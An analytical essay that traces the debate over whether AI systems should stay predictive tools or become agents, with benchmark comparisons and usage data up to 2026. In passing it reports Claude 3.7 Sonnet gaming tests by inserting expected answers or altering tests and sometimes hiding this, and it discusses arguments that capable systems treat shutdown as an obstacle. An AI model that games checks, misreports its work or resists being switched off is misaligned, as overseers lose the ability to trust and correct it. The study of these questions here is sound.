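Before Auto-GPT appeared, *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) had examined how much useful work people could get from a predictor without turning it into an agent. It proposed carefully choosing what the model predicts. For example, a user could show the model the start of a good researcher's project and have it predict the write-up from a year later. To do this well, the model would have to work out what the researcher would have discovered.

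*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) focuses most on the risk that a model will predict the work of a dangerous AI. If a prompt calls for a result that no human could plausibly achieve, the model may infer that an AI wrote it, and might then predict what a hostile superintelligence would write. The paper therefore recommends that users have the model predict only humans, including groups of humans and humans with better tools.

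That restriction limits the method to what Hubinger and colleagues call the "max human" level, which covers any task that some group of highly capable people could do under perfect conditions in a reasonable time, such as five years. A team of 20 excellent engineers working for five years provides 100 engineer-years of work, so a prediction of their final report could be very valuable. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that agents would outperform the method beyond that level. They hoped that the first AI systems powerful enough to transform society would still be below it, and that people could use those systems to work out how to align the next ones.

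Below the limit, they thought a predictor could compete. Most of the computing for a language model goes into its initial training on prediction, so a developer who wants a predictor can use the same first stage as everyone else. This argument holds only if later fine-tuning leaves the model a predictor. They weren't sure that reinforcement learning from human ratings does. If it doesn't, developers would have to stop using it or change it substantially.

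A predictor can produce long-term plans, which are an agent's most obvious advantage, by predicting a good human planner. An agent might still use its computing more efficiently. A predictor asked to design a bridge has to devote some capacity to irrelevant details, such as which of two synonyms an author will pick. Hubinger and colleagues thought this would make little difference, partly because a prompt can fix the style and partly because a good predictor has to decide what to concentrate on anyway. They acknowledged that such a predictor would be running some kind of internal search, which developers would have to keep directed at prediction.

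They saw one serious disadvantage in having models predict humans. Models solve hard problems better if they first write out intermediate steps, and a model that predicts a human will write the steps a human would. A person planning a journey might look up one timetable at a time because nobody can remember fifty. A model might do better to compare all fifty at once, then check the arithmetic three times because it often makes mistakes there. Imitating the person would keep it from using its larger memory or correcting for its weak arithmetic. Users could ask the model to predict a human who plans around an AI's abilities, but the model would then be more likely to start predicting AIs.

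This forecast held up well. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. The training rewarded reasoning that led to correct answers, whether or not a person would have reasoned that way. Models that mostly imitated human text had been at the frontier on hard reasoning problems for about four years. *The case for predictive models* similarly argues that such models are competitive, partly because they held this position "for the moment at least".

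o1 is not a clean win for agents, though. It could reason about a mathematics problem and give an answer without doing anything else, so it was still a tool by Gwern's opening definition. What lost its lead was imitation. A designer who wants to keep up without giving the model goals for the world can still reward correct answers, at the risk that the model learns to get its answers marked correct by other means.

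One critic of the proposal doubted that careful prompting would get enough out of a given model. If it doesn't, a developer who relies on prompting needs a larger model to do the same work, and the larger model may be more dangerous than a smaller one trained directly for the task.

Hubinger and colleagues thought that other users were among the largest difficulties. Rivals would probably copy a successful predictor, but they could prompt it however they liked. A reckless prompt costs almost nothing compared with training a new model. Even a member of the original team might write one, for example by asking for the stock prices of 2050 out of curiosity. Someone could also turn the predictor into an agent by training another model to choose actions, using the predictor to forecast each action's results and whether a human would approve of them. So even a competitive predictor may not remove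 the danger, because rival developers could use the same predictor unsafely.

### Does finishing long tasks require wanting something?

By late 2023 some people were asking when those who had expected agents would change their minds, since language models showed so little sign of wanting anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute, replied in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*. The models of the time were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects, and Soares argued that this was more or less the same fact:

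1. A long task in a large and surprising world meets obstacles that nobody could list in advance.
2. A system that finishes such tasks reliably has to notice each obstacle, find a way past it and turn back towards the same target.
3. Behaving like this is what it means to want something "in the behaviorist sense", whatever is going on inside.
4. So as AI systems get better at long tasks, they will increasingly behave as if they want things.

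Soares added that the target might not be the one the developers intended. Evolution, for example, selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans invented contraception. If a system has become very good at getting past obstacles, people who try to switch it off are another obstacle for it to get past.

The argument's first step is that nobody can simply ask a tool for a complete plan. Suppose a biologist wants instructions for a series of 20 experiments, each with three possible results that affect what to do next. A full plan would need 3²⁰ branches, or about 3.5 billion. A commenter replied that the biologist doesn't need the full plan, and can ask for the best next experiment each time a result comes in. That takes 20 questions, and the tool only has to answer them while the biologist keeps track of the goal.

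Paul Christiano's main objection was that a system can be good at saying which action would produce the most X without wanting X. If it gives equally good advice when asked about Y, its user controls what it "wants" by changing the prompt. Arguments about AI risk usually assume that people cannot control or test what an AI wants, and Christiano thought Soares's argument sounded alarming mainly because it switched between two meanings of "want". By Soares's definition, a language model that suggests ways around obstacles has wants once somebody connects it to a machine that can act on them.

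Another commenter said that whether something counts as a tool depends on where you draw its boundary. A calculator is a tool even when it is part of a missile, but the whole missile is not. Likewise, a scaffold can persistently pursue a goal that the model inside it does not have. The commenter did not find this reassuring, because developers who want to solve harder tasks have an incentive to give the whole system more freedom to deal with obstacles. If they keep doing this, the system may become dangerous even if nobody has trained a model with goals.

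Auto-GPT's persistence came from a loop and a line of text, so the objection is right about what is possible. Auto-GPT is weaker evidence that this approach works well, because it was bad at long tasks. Soares could answer that developers fixed this by training models on whether they finished the task, which is how one would expect a model to come to want things.

There is some evidence that it did. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that AI systems become more driven as developers train them to be more effective. It cites Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that sometimes made programs pass their tests by inserting the expected answers or altering the tests. Neither Anthropic nor the users had asked for this, and some users reported that the model hid what it had done. The model persistently pursued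 a target that appeared nowhere in the prompt, as Soares's second claim predicts. But that target was to pass the tests in front of it, which doesn't show a want that lasts from one task to the next. Christiano's supporters had pointed out that the danger depends heavily on how far ahead a want extends.

One commenter tried to turn the dispute into a bet. They gave a 70% chance that by 1 December 2025 AI would write novels that readers liked at least as often as a randomly chosen novel from an American bookshop. If that happened, they were 85% confident that a model about as tool-like as GPT-4 could do it. Others replied that nobody knew how to measure "tool-like", and that this was nearly the whole disagreement. The date has passed, but even a successful AI novel would not settle the second prediction, which depends on how tool-like the model is.

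### Agency without anyone designing it

In late 2021, Gwern drew a different lesson from language models. Gwern thought the 2016 argument in the tool debate still stood, but now put more weight on how blurred the line between tools and agents had become. Gwern argued that agency can appear without engineers building it in by hand, much as security holes and Turing-completeness (the ability to run any program) often turn up in systems whose designers never intended them. On this view, capable systems have agency by default, and keeping it out takes work.

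A commenter defended this position in 2023 by arguing that language models learn how agents behave because agents produced nearly all of the models' training text. The commenter said that the models write plans nobody requested and can usefully control robots without further training. The commenter also recalled that within weeks of GPT-3's release in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it autonomous. Their opponent replied that the models do not try to escape, but respond to a stimulus and then stop.

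Both descriptions fit the models of 2023, because they are about different things. The ability to portray an agent does seem to come with good prediction of human text, since predicting a negotiator well requires some grasp of what negotiators want. This does not imply that the model has a standing goal of its own, and the first models run by themselves lost track of their tasks too easily rather than pursuing them too persistently. The ability is still a problem for a non-agentic design, because a developer who sells a strong predictor of human behaviour also sells most of what a customer needs to build an agent.

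Language models had become generally capable without being trained to pursue goals, which counts against the strongest version of Gwern's claim about thinking. His claim about demand held up much better. One programmer took 16 days to publish a program that ran GPT-4 in a loop, and thousands of people tried it, although it was slower and less reliable than using the model directly. Since people wanted agents before agents worked well, their enthusiasm is poor evidence of how much an agent could do that a tool could not.

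## 2024 to 2026: how much better systems that act perform than systems that only answer

By late 2026 agents could do far more than Auto-GPT. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 took 30 hours to formalise the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which means writing it in a form a computer can check. Fable 5.2 differs from GPT-3 in several ways at once, so this result doesn't show how much a system gains by being an agent. Its developers trained it on the results of its work, it can search the web and run programs, and it can compute for hours before it finishes. A non-agentic system could not have goals for the world, but it could still compute for hours and perhaps use some of the tools. The best evidence about V, the agent's extra value, therefore comes from comparing agents with non-agentic systems that are otherwise as similar as possible.

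### The same model with and without tools

Humanity's Last Exam is a set of 2,500 very hard questions from many academic fields. Developers often run it twice on the same model, once with reasoning alone and once with tools such as web search. A summary of how Anthropic ran the test, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, gives both scores for Claude Mythos Preview. A forum thread on Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 gives both for that model, and LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives both for DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813, a Chinese model.

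| Model | Without tools | With tools | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 30% |

Each row compares a model with itself, so different training can't explain the gain. But not all of the extra points are due to tools. With tools, Mythos Preview could use up to three million tokens on a question, so it may have computed for longer. The evaluators also had to block websites that discuss the exam and mark any answer the model found there as wrong. DeepSeek's model gained the most, probably because a search engine helps more when a model knows less, although the companies' tools may also differ.

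Claude Fable 5.2 scored 74.2% with tools. If tools helped it about as much as they helped the two Claude models in the table, it would score 66% to 69% without them, which is more than Mythos 5 scored with them. On this exam, using a newer model probably raised the score more than adding tools did.

The advantage here comes from tools and some additional computation. In both columns, the system answers a question and a person decides what to do with the answer. Gwern would count each web search as an action, but a search changes very little in the world. Some useful tools don't reach outside the computer at all. A program that adds up a column of figures, for example, gives the model no more influence over the world than a pocket calculator would. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports scores of 72.7% with Anthropic's own scaffold and 87.6% with Python on GDP.pdf, a set of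 100 tasks based on real PDF documents.

Tools matter far more when the answer is on the web and hard to find. In April 2025 OpenAI released BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 such questions. Wei, Sun and colleagues, who built it, wrote questions whose short answers are easy to check once somebody has found them. People who tried the questions gave up on about 70% of them after two hours. The launch results come close to a test of tools and reasoning separately:

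| System | Can browse | Trained to reason at length | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | No | 0.6% |
| GPT-4o with browsing | Yes | No | 1.9% |
| o1 | No | Yes | 9.9% |
| Deep Research | Yes | Yes | 51.5% |

A browser added only 1.3 points to GPT-4o's score, and reasoning alone added 9.3. If the two gains simply added up, a system with both would score about 11%, but Deep Research scored 51.5%. OpenAI built Deep Research on a later model than o1 and trained it with reinforcement learning to browse, so o1 with a browser might not score as high.

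This is better evidence for agency than the exam scores are. To answer a BrowseComp question, a system has to notice that a search has failed, come up with another and keep returning to the question. Soares had described this kind of persistence as wanting something, in the behaviourist sense. But Deep Research pursues the answer to the question it has been given. A company could sell the same system as a research assistant that never sends an email or buys anything.

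Scores have since risen substantially. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 gives 83.73% for a single agent and 86.57% for a team of agents. For Mythos 5, the forum thread lists 88.0% and 93.3%. The Mythos 5 team made 44% fewer errors than the single agent, although it used the same model and the same web. Most of that gain probably comes from more computation, since several agents can follow several leads at once. Anthropic first published slightly higher figures for Opus 4.6. Its staff then found more cases in which the model reached the answer by an unintended route, so they marked three single-agent answers wrong, which lowered the single-agent score by about a quarter of a point.

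### Training on results or on prediction alone

Reinforcement learning is the step that could give a model goals, so its benefit matters more to this dispute than the benefit of giving the model a browser. In January 2025, DeepSeek published an unusually clean comparison, in which it took a base model that had only learned to predict text and rewarded it mainly for correct final answers. The share of problems the model solved in one attempt on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model also began to write much longer answers during training, so part of the improvement came from using more computation per answer.

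In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions given this kind of training. They gave each model many attempts at each problem and counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right. The trained versions did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them with dozens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of science and mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts.

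A made-up test of 100 problems shows how this can happen. Suppose the base model has a 5% chance per attempt on 80 of the problems and no chance on the other 20. The trained model has a 90% chance on 60 problems and no chance on the other 40. With one attempt per problem, the base model solves 4 on average and the trained model solves 54. With 100 attempts per problem, the base model solves nearly all of its 80, because its chance of solving each one at least once is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. The trained model still solves at most 60. Training has made the model reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes, but has reduced the number it can solve at all by 20.

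If this is what happens, much of the advantage of reinforcement learning is that it saves computation. In the example, the base model needs 45 attempts to have a 90% chance of solving a problem that the trained model solves 90% of the time on its first try. That is an alignment tax of 4,400% by Leike's measure, far above the 10% that he thought might already be prohibitive.

Someone or something also has to identify the correct attempt. A computer can check a formal proof or run a program's tests in moments, so the base model's many attempts are useful for those tasks. But a lawyer who needs five minutes to check a draft contract would need more than eight hours to check 100. The trained model is much better for that lawyer, even if the base model's best draft is just as good.

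Several later papers complicate the finding. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025), Wen, Liu and colleagues pointed out that a model can reach a correct final number through bad reasoning, and that 100 attempts give it many chances to do so. When they counted only answers with correct reasoning, the trained models kept an advantage at large numbers of attempts. In *ProRL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks than usual. It solved some problems that its base model never solved in any number of attempts, much as AlphaGo found good moves that were rare or absent in human games. The base models' ability to catch up may therefore be due more to short training than to a general limit of reinforcement learning.

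Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, improved a base model without training it. Their method draws answers in proportion to a power of the probability that the base model gives them. If a model gives two answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, raising both to the fourth power and rescaling gives about 0.84 and 0.16, so the method picks the more likely answer more often. To do this for whole answers, it generates and compares many partial drafts. The method nearly matched reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on some other tasks, including programming, but it generated several times as much text.

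On short problems with checkable answers, a pure predictor with more computation can recover much of what reinforcement learning adds. The remaining advantage comes from training on results, but the result here is a correct answer, so this isn't quite an advantage of having goals for the world. No one has run the same comparison on tasks that take days, where a base model would have to guess hundreds of steps correctly in a row before any check could help it.

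### Choosing the next experiment

Gwern predicted that systems would learn more if they chose their own experiments. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments in AI research. They wrote eight tasks and kept them secret, so no model could have seen the solutions. The tasks include choosing training data for a language model and making a model resist hostile prompts.

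The model under test, called the Researcher, describes an experiment in words. A second model, called the Coder, writes the program, runs it on a single GPU and reports the results. The Researcher then designs the next experiment, and the cycle repeats until the experiments have used 40 hours of GPU time or 120 hours have passed. The Coder is always Claude Opus 4.8, so the scores depend much more on the choice of experiments than on programming skill. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who used the same Coder and could not use AI to design experiments. The best human attempt at each task became the standard.

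Their main measure is the *compute multiplier*. If s is the final score of whichever run did worse, then

compute multiplier = (processor hours the expert needed to reach s) / (processor hours the model needed to reach s).

For example, a model that needs 20 hours to reach the score an expert reached in 40 has a multiplier of 2. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. OpenAI's o1 had a multiplier of only 0.07. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and about every 3 months after that. The quality of the final result, regardless of the computing used, doubled only every 14.6 months, and that rate did not increase.

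These figures compare models with people, so they don't measure what a model gains from being an agent. Jaffe and Sherburn came closer to measuring this when they tested their own set-up. They compared runs in which Opus 4.8 did the whole job, writing and running its own code, with runs in which it was a Researcher who had to go through the Coder. The multiplier was 0.80 when it did everything and 0.84 when it only gave instructions, a difference well within the margin of error. Doing everything was cheaper, at $101 a run instead of $190.

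A model that decides what to try can thus hand over the execution with no loss that this test could detect. That is encouraging for designs in which a system recommends and somebody else acts. However, the Researcher is still an agent, since it pursues a high score through many rounds of experiments, and the Coder carries out its requests immediately, whereas a human reviewer would be slower.

If a run has 60 experiments and a person takes 10 minutes to approve each one, approval adds 10 hours. That may fit easily into the schedule, because the processor is idle for 80 of the 120 hours allowed. At $119 an hour, the rate Jaffe and Sherburn used for their experts, approval also adds $1,190, which brings the cost of the run to about $1,470. That is roughly five times the cost without approvals, but only a sixth of what an expert costs. Approving every experiment would be a heavy alignment tax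 compared with an unsupervised agent, but a laboratory that now pays human researchers could still save money.

Some of what TasteVal measures is just how much computation a model uses. Jaffe and Sherburn made a version of Claude Opus 5.0 that had to keep thinking between experiments until it had written 200,000 tokens or the current experiment had finished. This version was 1.38 times as efficient as the original and cost 53% more, although the interval, 0.86 to 2.18, is consistent with no effect. In its longer deliberations, it often wrote down a numerical prediction before an experiment and decided in advance which results would make it stop.

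A clear target also helped. On four tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring rule and the validation data, so the models had to work out what counted as progress. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be chance, but it suggests that agents' advantage will be largest where success can be measured quickly and easily.

Part of the skill is pure prediction. Jaffe and Sherburn gave models a description of an experiment and the earlier scores from the same run, and asked them to predict the experiment's score. Repeating the last score gives an error of 0.608, and random variation means that even a perfect predictor would have an error of at least 0.211. The models have closed about half of that gap. A human researcher could use such a predictor to skip experiments that would probably fail, and so get some of the benefit that Gwern attributed to agents.

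### Tasks that take hours or days

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by the length of the tasks they can finish. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. They timed skilled people on software tasks that took from seconds to many hours, had AI agents attempt the same tasks, and fitted a curve to the results. In simplified form,

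chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the time a person needs, β sets how quickly success falls off, and h is the agent's *time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. With a horizon of one hour and β = 0.86, an agent succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks.

In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about 50 minutes, and the longest horizon had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. In February 2026 METR estimated 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The interval was wide, from 6 to 98 hours, because the model could already do nearly every task in the collection. The trend reflects better base models, more reinforcement learning, better scaffolds and more computation, so it doesn't show which mattered most. Anthropic similarly reported that Claude Fable 5's lead over its other models grew with task length and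 complexity, but those models are agents too.

Tools have no time horizon of their own, because a person has to run programs for them. Suppose an agent needs 300 commands to finish a task that would take a person 14.5 hours. If the model only proposes the commands, and a person reads and runs each one in a minute, the person works for five hours. The tool saves almost two thirds of the person's time, while the agent saves nearly all of it. Most of the agent's advantage on such tasks is that it can run commands itself, which saves human labour. The model needs the same knowledge in both cases, but even when it only proposes commands, it has to keep track of the goal to choose the next one well.

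Comparisons between the newest agents also reflect both each agent's ability and how much computation it uses. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) describes results on FrontierCode, which tests whether a change to a program is good enough for a real open-source project to accept. Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% at its second-highest effort setting, against 41.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. At its highest setting, Fable 5.2 cost $44.70 a task and scored lower than at its second-highest, so more computation doesn't always help. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks the model first of 74 on a broader set of tests. In those tests, it generated 275 million tokens, nearly four times the median of comparable models, and took 44 minutes per task.

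A program can check the answers to most of these tests, but it often cannot check ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of capabilities. An agent below that standard may still be worth using if it is cheap enough, but somebody has to check its work, which cancels part of the saving expected from removing the reviewer.

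### Predictors without an agentic rival

In some fields the best systems pursue no goals, and an agent would add little. GenCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, learned from decades of past weather. Price and colleagues (2024) found it more accurate than the ensemble forecasts of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, then the leading system of its kind, on 97.2% of 1,320 combinations of variable, altitude and lead time. It produces a 15-day forecast in about eight minutes on one chip. Acting on the atmosphere would not improve its forecasts, and the data it needs already exist.

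The same is true of much of biology. AlphaFold 3 (2024) predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, drugs and other molecules. AlphaGenome (2025) takes in up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how changing one letter would affect the activity of genes. It matched or beat the best existing models in 24 of 26 tests of such effects. Both learned from measurements people had already made. They show that an expert predictor without goals can be the most capable system in its field, as Drexler expected of specialised services.

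An agent with access to AlphaFold can use its predictions and then order the next experiment, so Gwern could argue that the agent has everything the predictor has and more. The extra value comes from ordering experiments, since AlphaFold's predictions are equally accurate whoever uses them. A laboratory that keeps AlphaFold as a tool and has its researchers decide what to test therefore loses only the time and labour an agent would save.

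General models have also begun to compete with specialised ones. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (November 2026) describes how GPT-6.2 designed proteins by reasoning and writing code. Laboratory tests found evidence of binding for all five target molecules, and about 11% of the designs bound. Specialised models helped supply the amino acid sequences and choose which candidates to test. If each design independently had an 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 50 would have a 99.7% chance of finding at least one that bound.

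This result is stronger evidence for the value of tools than for the value of goals. GPT-6.2 contributed broad knowledge of proteins, the specialised models contributed predictions, and people ran the experiments. A non-agentic system that proposed the same designs would have been just as useful to the laboratory. Results from robotics also suggest that general knowledge helps, though the systems there all have to act. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Fable 5.2 controlled a simulated two-armed robot better than most AI systems built to control robots. It also controls physical robots much better than earlier Claude models did, even on tasks it was not explicitly trained to do.

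The most striking recent progress is in prediction. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) reports how well the company's successive base models predict unseen text, in this case its own code. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) uses these data to calculate that prediction loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it had from 2022 through 2025. The usual scaling laws, however, would suggest a slowdown.

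The loss is the average of −log p, the penalty language models receive in training, where p is the probability the model gives to the token that comes next. If the loss falls by 0.1, p rises by about 10.5% on a geometric average, and the probability of a 100-token passage rises by a factor of e¹⁰, or about 22,000.

None of this gain comes from goals or tools, because the test only scores predictions. The gain is evidence against the view that prediction has reached its limits and that all further progress must come from reinforcement learning. But it helps non-agentic AI and agents about equally, because developers build agents on the same base models, and a better predictor usually becomes a better agent a few months later. Agents may also have helped to produce the improvement. OpenAI thought AI could conceivably bring many rapid further advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and some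 TasteVal tasks consist of designing better predictors.

### Open-ended research

Agents look weaker where nobody has specified the question or how to measure success. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the solutions that AI Researchers submitted, according to how much each departed from published work. Many followed an existing recipe or combined published components, and some changed a component. None contained a component new to the literature, nor did any of about 1,600 further experiments from the most efficient runs.

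The human experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a recipe, 72% combined existing components and 8% modified an existing component. Forty hours on a single processor may be too little for invention, or the tasks may not need it. The experts handled uncertainty better. The best of them first measured how much a result varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress.

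Problems of judgement also appear when people use a model as an assistant. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which teams used Claude Mythos 5.2 to plan scientific projects within 16 hours. Of the 16 participants who worked on viruses that infect bacteria, 13 thought they could not have finished in time without it, but no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic found the model "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty" because it tended to overestimate the originality of small variations on existing work.

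Anthropic's TASTE, an unrelated test with a similar name, isolates this kind of judgement. A model reads two proposals for AI safety research and tries to choose the one that experienced researchers preferred. Guessing would score 50%. Claude Fable 5 scored 48% at low reasoning effort and 60% at its maximum, so more computation helped, but Anthropic estimates that human researchers would agree with the answers 77% of the time. The model only has to choose, so its weakness isn't due to a lack of affordances and would hold back an adviser as much as an agent.

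Inside AI companies, the gains from agents are large, but people still direct the work. According to Mowshowitz, METR estimated in November 2026 that AI was speeding up research and development at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 had described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". As long as models choose research questions less well than people do, removing the person saves time but makes the work worse. A tool that leaves the choice to a person is therefore at less of a disadvantage to an agent in research than in software, where a test can show within seconds whether the agent has succeeded.

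## 2025 to 2026: what users and companies chose, and what agents' failures cost

The argument from competition also depends on people choosing agents once agents are more capable. Thousands of people tried Auto-GPT before it worked well, but that didn't show they would rely on it. By 2026 AI companies had large records of usage by people who could choose between a chatbot and an agent.

### From asking to delegating

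In mid-2025 most people used ChatGPT for advice or help with writing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations on consumer accounts. It classified 49% of messages as requests for information or advice, 40% as requests to perform a task, and 11% as expressions of views or feelings. Requests for information or advice were growing faster than requests to perform tasks, and received better ratings from users. According to eDiscovery Today's *Briefing Document Overview How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), the share of requests for information or advice had reached 52% by mid-2025.

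Even the 40% mostly didn't involve agency, since someone who asks for a draft email still decides whether to send it. At work, 56% of messages were requests to do something, but nearly three quarters of those were for writing, and writing requests were usually to edit, translate or criticise text the user already had. Demand for tools was clearly huge. But the sample excluded business accounts, and OpenAI had released Codex, its agent for programming and other work, only that April and in a limited form. The study therefore can't show what people prefer when a good agent is available.

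OpenAI's data from a year later come closer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in three groups over 28 days:

| Group | Active users who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
| Organisations | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI's own staff | Almost all | 99.8% |

The two columns differ so much because agents generate so many tokens. Under 1% of individuals accounted for 16.5% of the tokens, so on average they must have generated at least 20 times as many in Codex as the average user did in ChatGPT. In organisations the ratio is about 10. An agent that rewrites a program four times before it works will use more tokens than a chatbot that gives one good answer, so the token shares exaggerate how much useful work has moved to agents. The products also overlap, since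 about 40% of Codex turns used no external tool and 22% of ChatGPT turns used one.

It is clearer that use of agents is growing. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June 2026, and the share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Use also spread beyond programming. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that between February and June the number of weekly users at client companies grew 108-fold in legal departments and 41-fold in sales, compared with fivefold in engineering, though legal departments must have started from a very low base.

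OpenAI's staff are an extreme case, since they can use as much AI as they like and their employer sells the product. Johnston and colleagues treat their use as an indication of what adoption may look like with few obstacles. The paper also cites Yang and colleagues' comparison of two products from the AI search company Perplexity, one that searches and a more autonomous one that carries out tasks on a computer. On matched tasks, the more autonomous product finished sooner, and people tried a wider range of tasks with it, advantages that a non-agentic product would have to give up.

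Anthropic's products differ in much the same way. For the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, Anthropic (2026) had a classifier rate how much Claude decided for itself in each conversation, on a scale from 1 to 5. Claude Code, the company's programming agent, averaged 0.37 points higher than ordinary chat and Cowork, a product for office work. About two thirds of the difference arose because people delegated more to Claude Code on the same kinds of task. Producing a blog post took a median of 13 rounds of back-and-forth in chat or Cowork, but a single human prompt in Claude Code. Some of the gap remained when the products used the same model, so the product seems to matter at least as much as the model.

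Chat users, by contrast, have not steadily given up control. In the March edition, Anthropic found that the share of collaborative conversations, in which Claude complements the user's abilities, had risen slightly. Delegation seems to be growing mainly because people are moving to products designed for it.

People who delegate more also seem happier about it. In a survey of about 9,700 Claude users, those who delegated the most were the most optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and chances of finding work. This may only be because enthusiasts delegate more, and the sample was far from typical, with 12% women and about 30% in computing or mathematical jobs. But the survey gives no sign that heavy users regret delegating.

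### When a reviewer helps

Most people who use agents still supervise them, though less often step by step. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it act without their approval for each action in about 20% of sessions, and the most experienced users in more than 40%. The experienced users had moved to watching it and stepping in, and they interrupted it in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users.

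Whether this makes results worse depends on what the reviewer would have contributed. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 106 experiments in their 2024 meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, a person and an AI working together did worse than the better of the two alone. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while teams did significantly better at creating content. Teams also gained when the person alone was better than the AI alone, and lost when the AI was better.

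A competent reviewer can make an AI's results worse, and as the AI gets better, the same reviewer finds it harder to improve them. Suppose an AI gets 90 of 100 cases right. If a reviewer corrects 4 of its 10 errors but also changes 8 of its correct answers to wrong ones, the team gets 86 right. To avoid lowering the score, the reviewer must spoil no more than 4 of the 90 correct answers. If the AI improves until it makes 2 errors in 100, and the reviewer still corrects 40% of them, the reviewer must spoil fewer than one correct answer in 120.

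This counts all errors equally, though their costs often differ. If each missed error costs $50,000 and each spoiled answer costs $100, the first reviewer saves $200,000 by catching errors and loses $800 by spoiling answers. Review is worth most where errors are rare but very damaging. These are also the errors that worry alignment researchers. The experiments in the meta-analysis dated from 2020 to 2023 and mostly tested older systems on short tasks, so they are weak evidence about how well people supervise an agent that works for hours.

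Supervising today's agents takes a lot of time. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents wrote. *An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports from the same study that agents spent 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. The share of sessions employees devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%.

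The bottleneck formula in Gwern's argument implies that an infinitely fast model would shorten such a session by only a fifth, while removing the wait would make it five times as fast. But a waiting agent costs very little, and its user may be at lunch or busy with another agent. The scarce resource is the person's attention, so an employer gains more from agents that need fewer decisions than from agents that get their decisions sooner. OpenAI reports that the heaviest 1% of users within the company regularly ran more than 60 hours of agent work in a day, which is more than anyone could follow as it happened.

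Reviewers may also lose the ability to judge what they read, as Gwern warned. In Anthropic's survey, people who delegated heavily said they were learning as much as everyone else, but people are bad at noticing when their own skills fade. Experience still seems to matter for difficult work. Peter McCrory, an economist at Anthropic, told Axios in *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) that Claude does worst on the most complex tasks people give it, which makes human direction more valuable on those tasks.

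### Checking only the end of the chain

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models a job as a series of steps, each of which a firm can give to a person or to AI. When AI performs several steps in a row, a person checks only the last result, so the firm pays for one check however long the chain is. However, a longer chain is more likely to fail somewhere.

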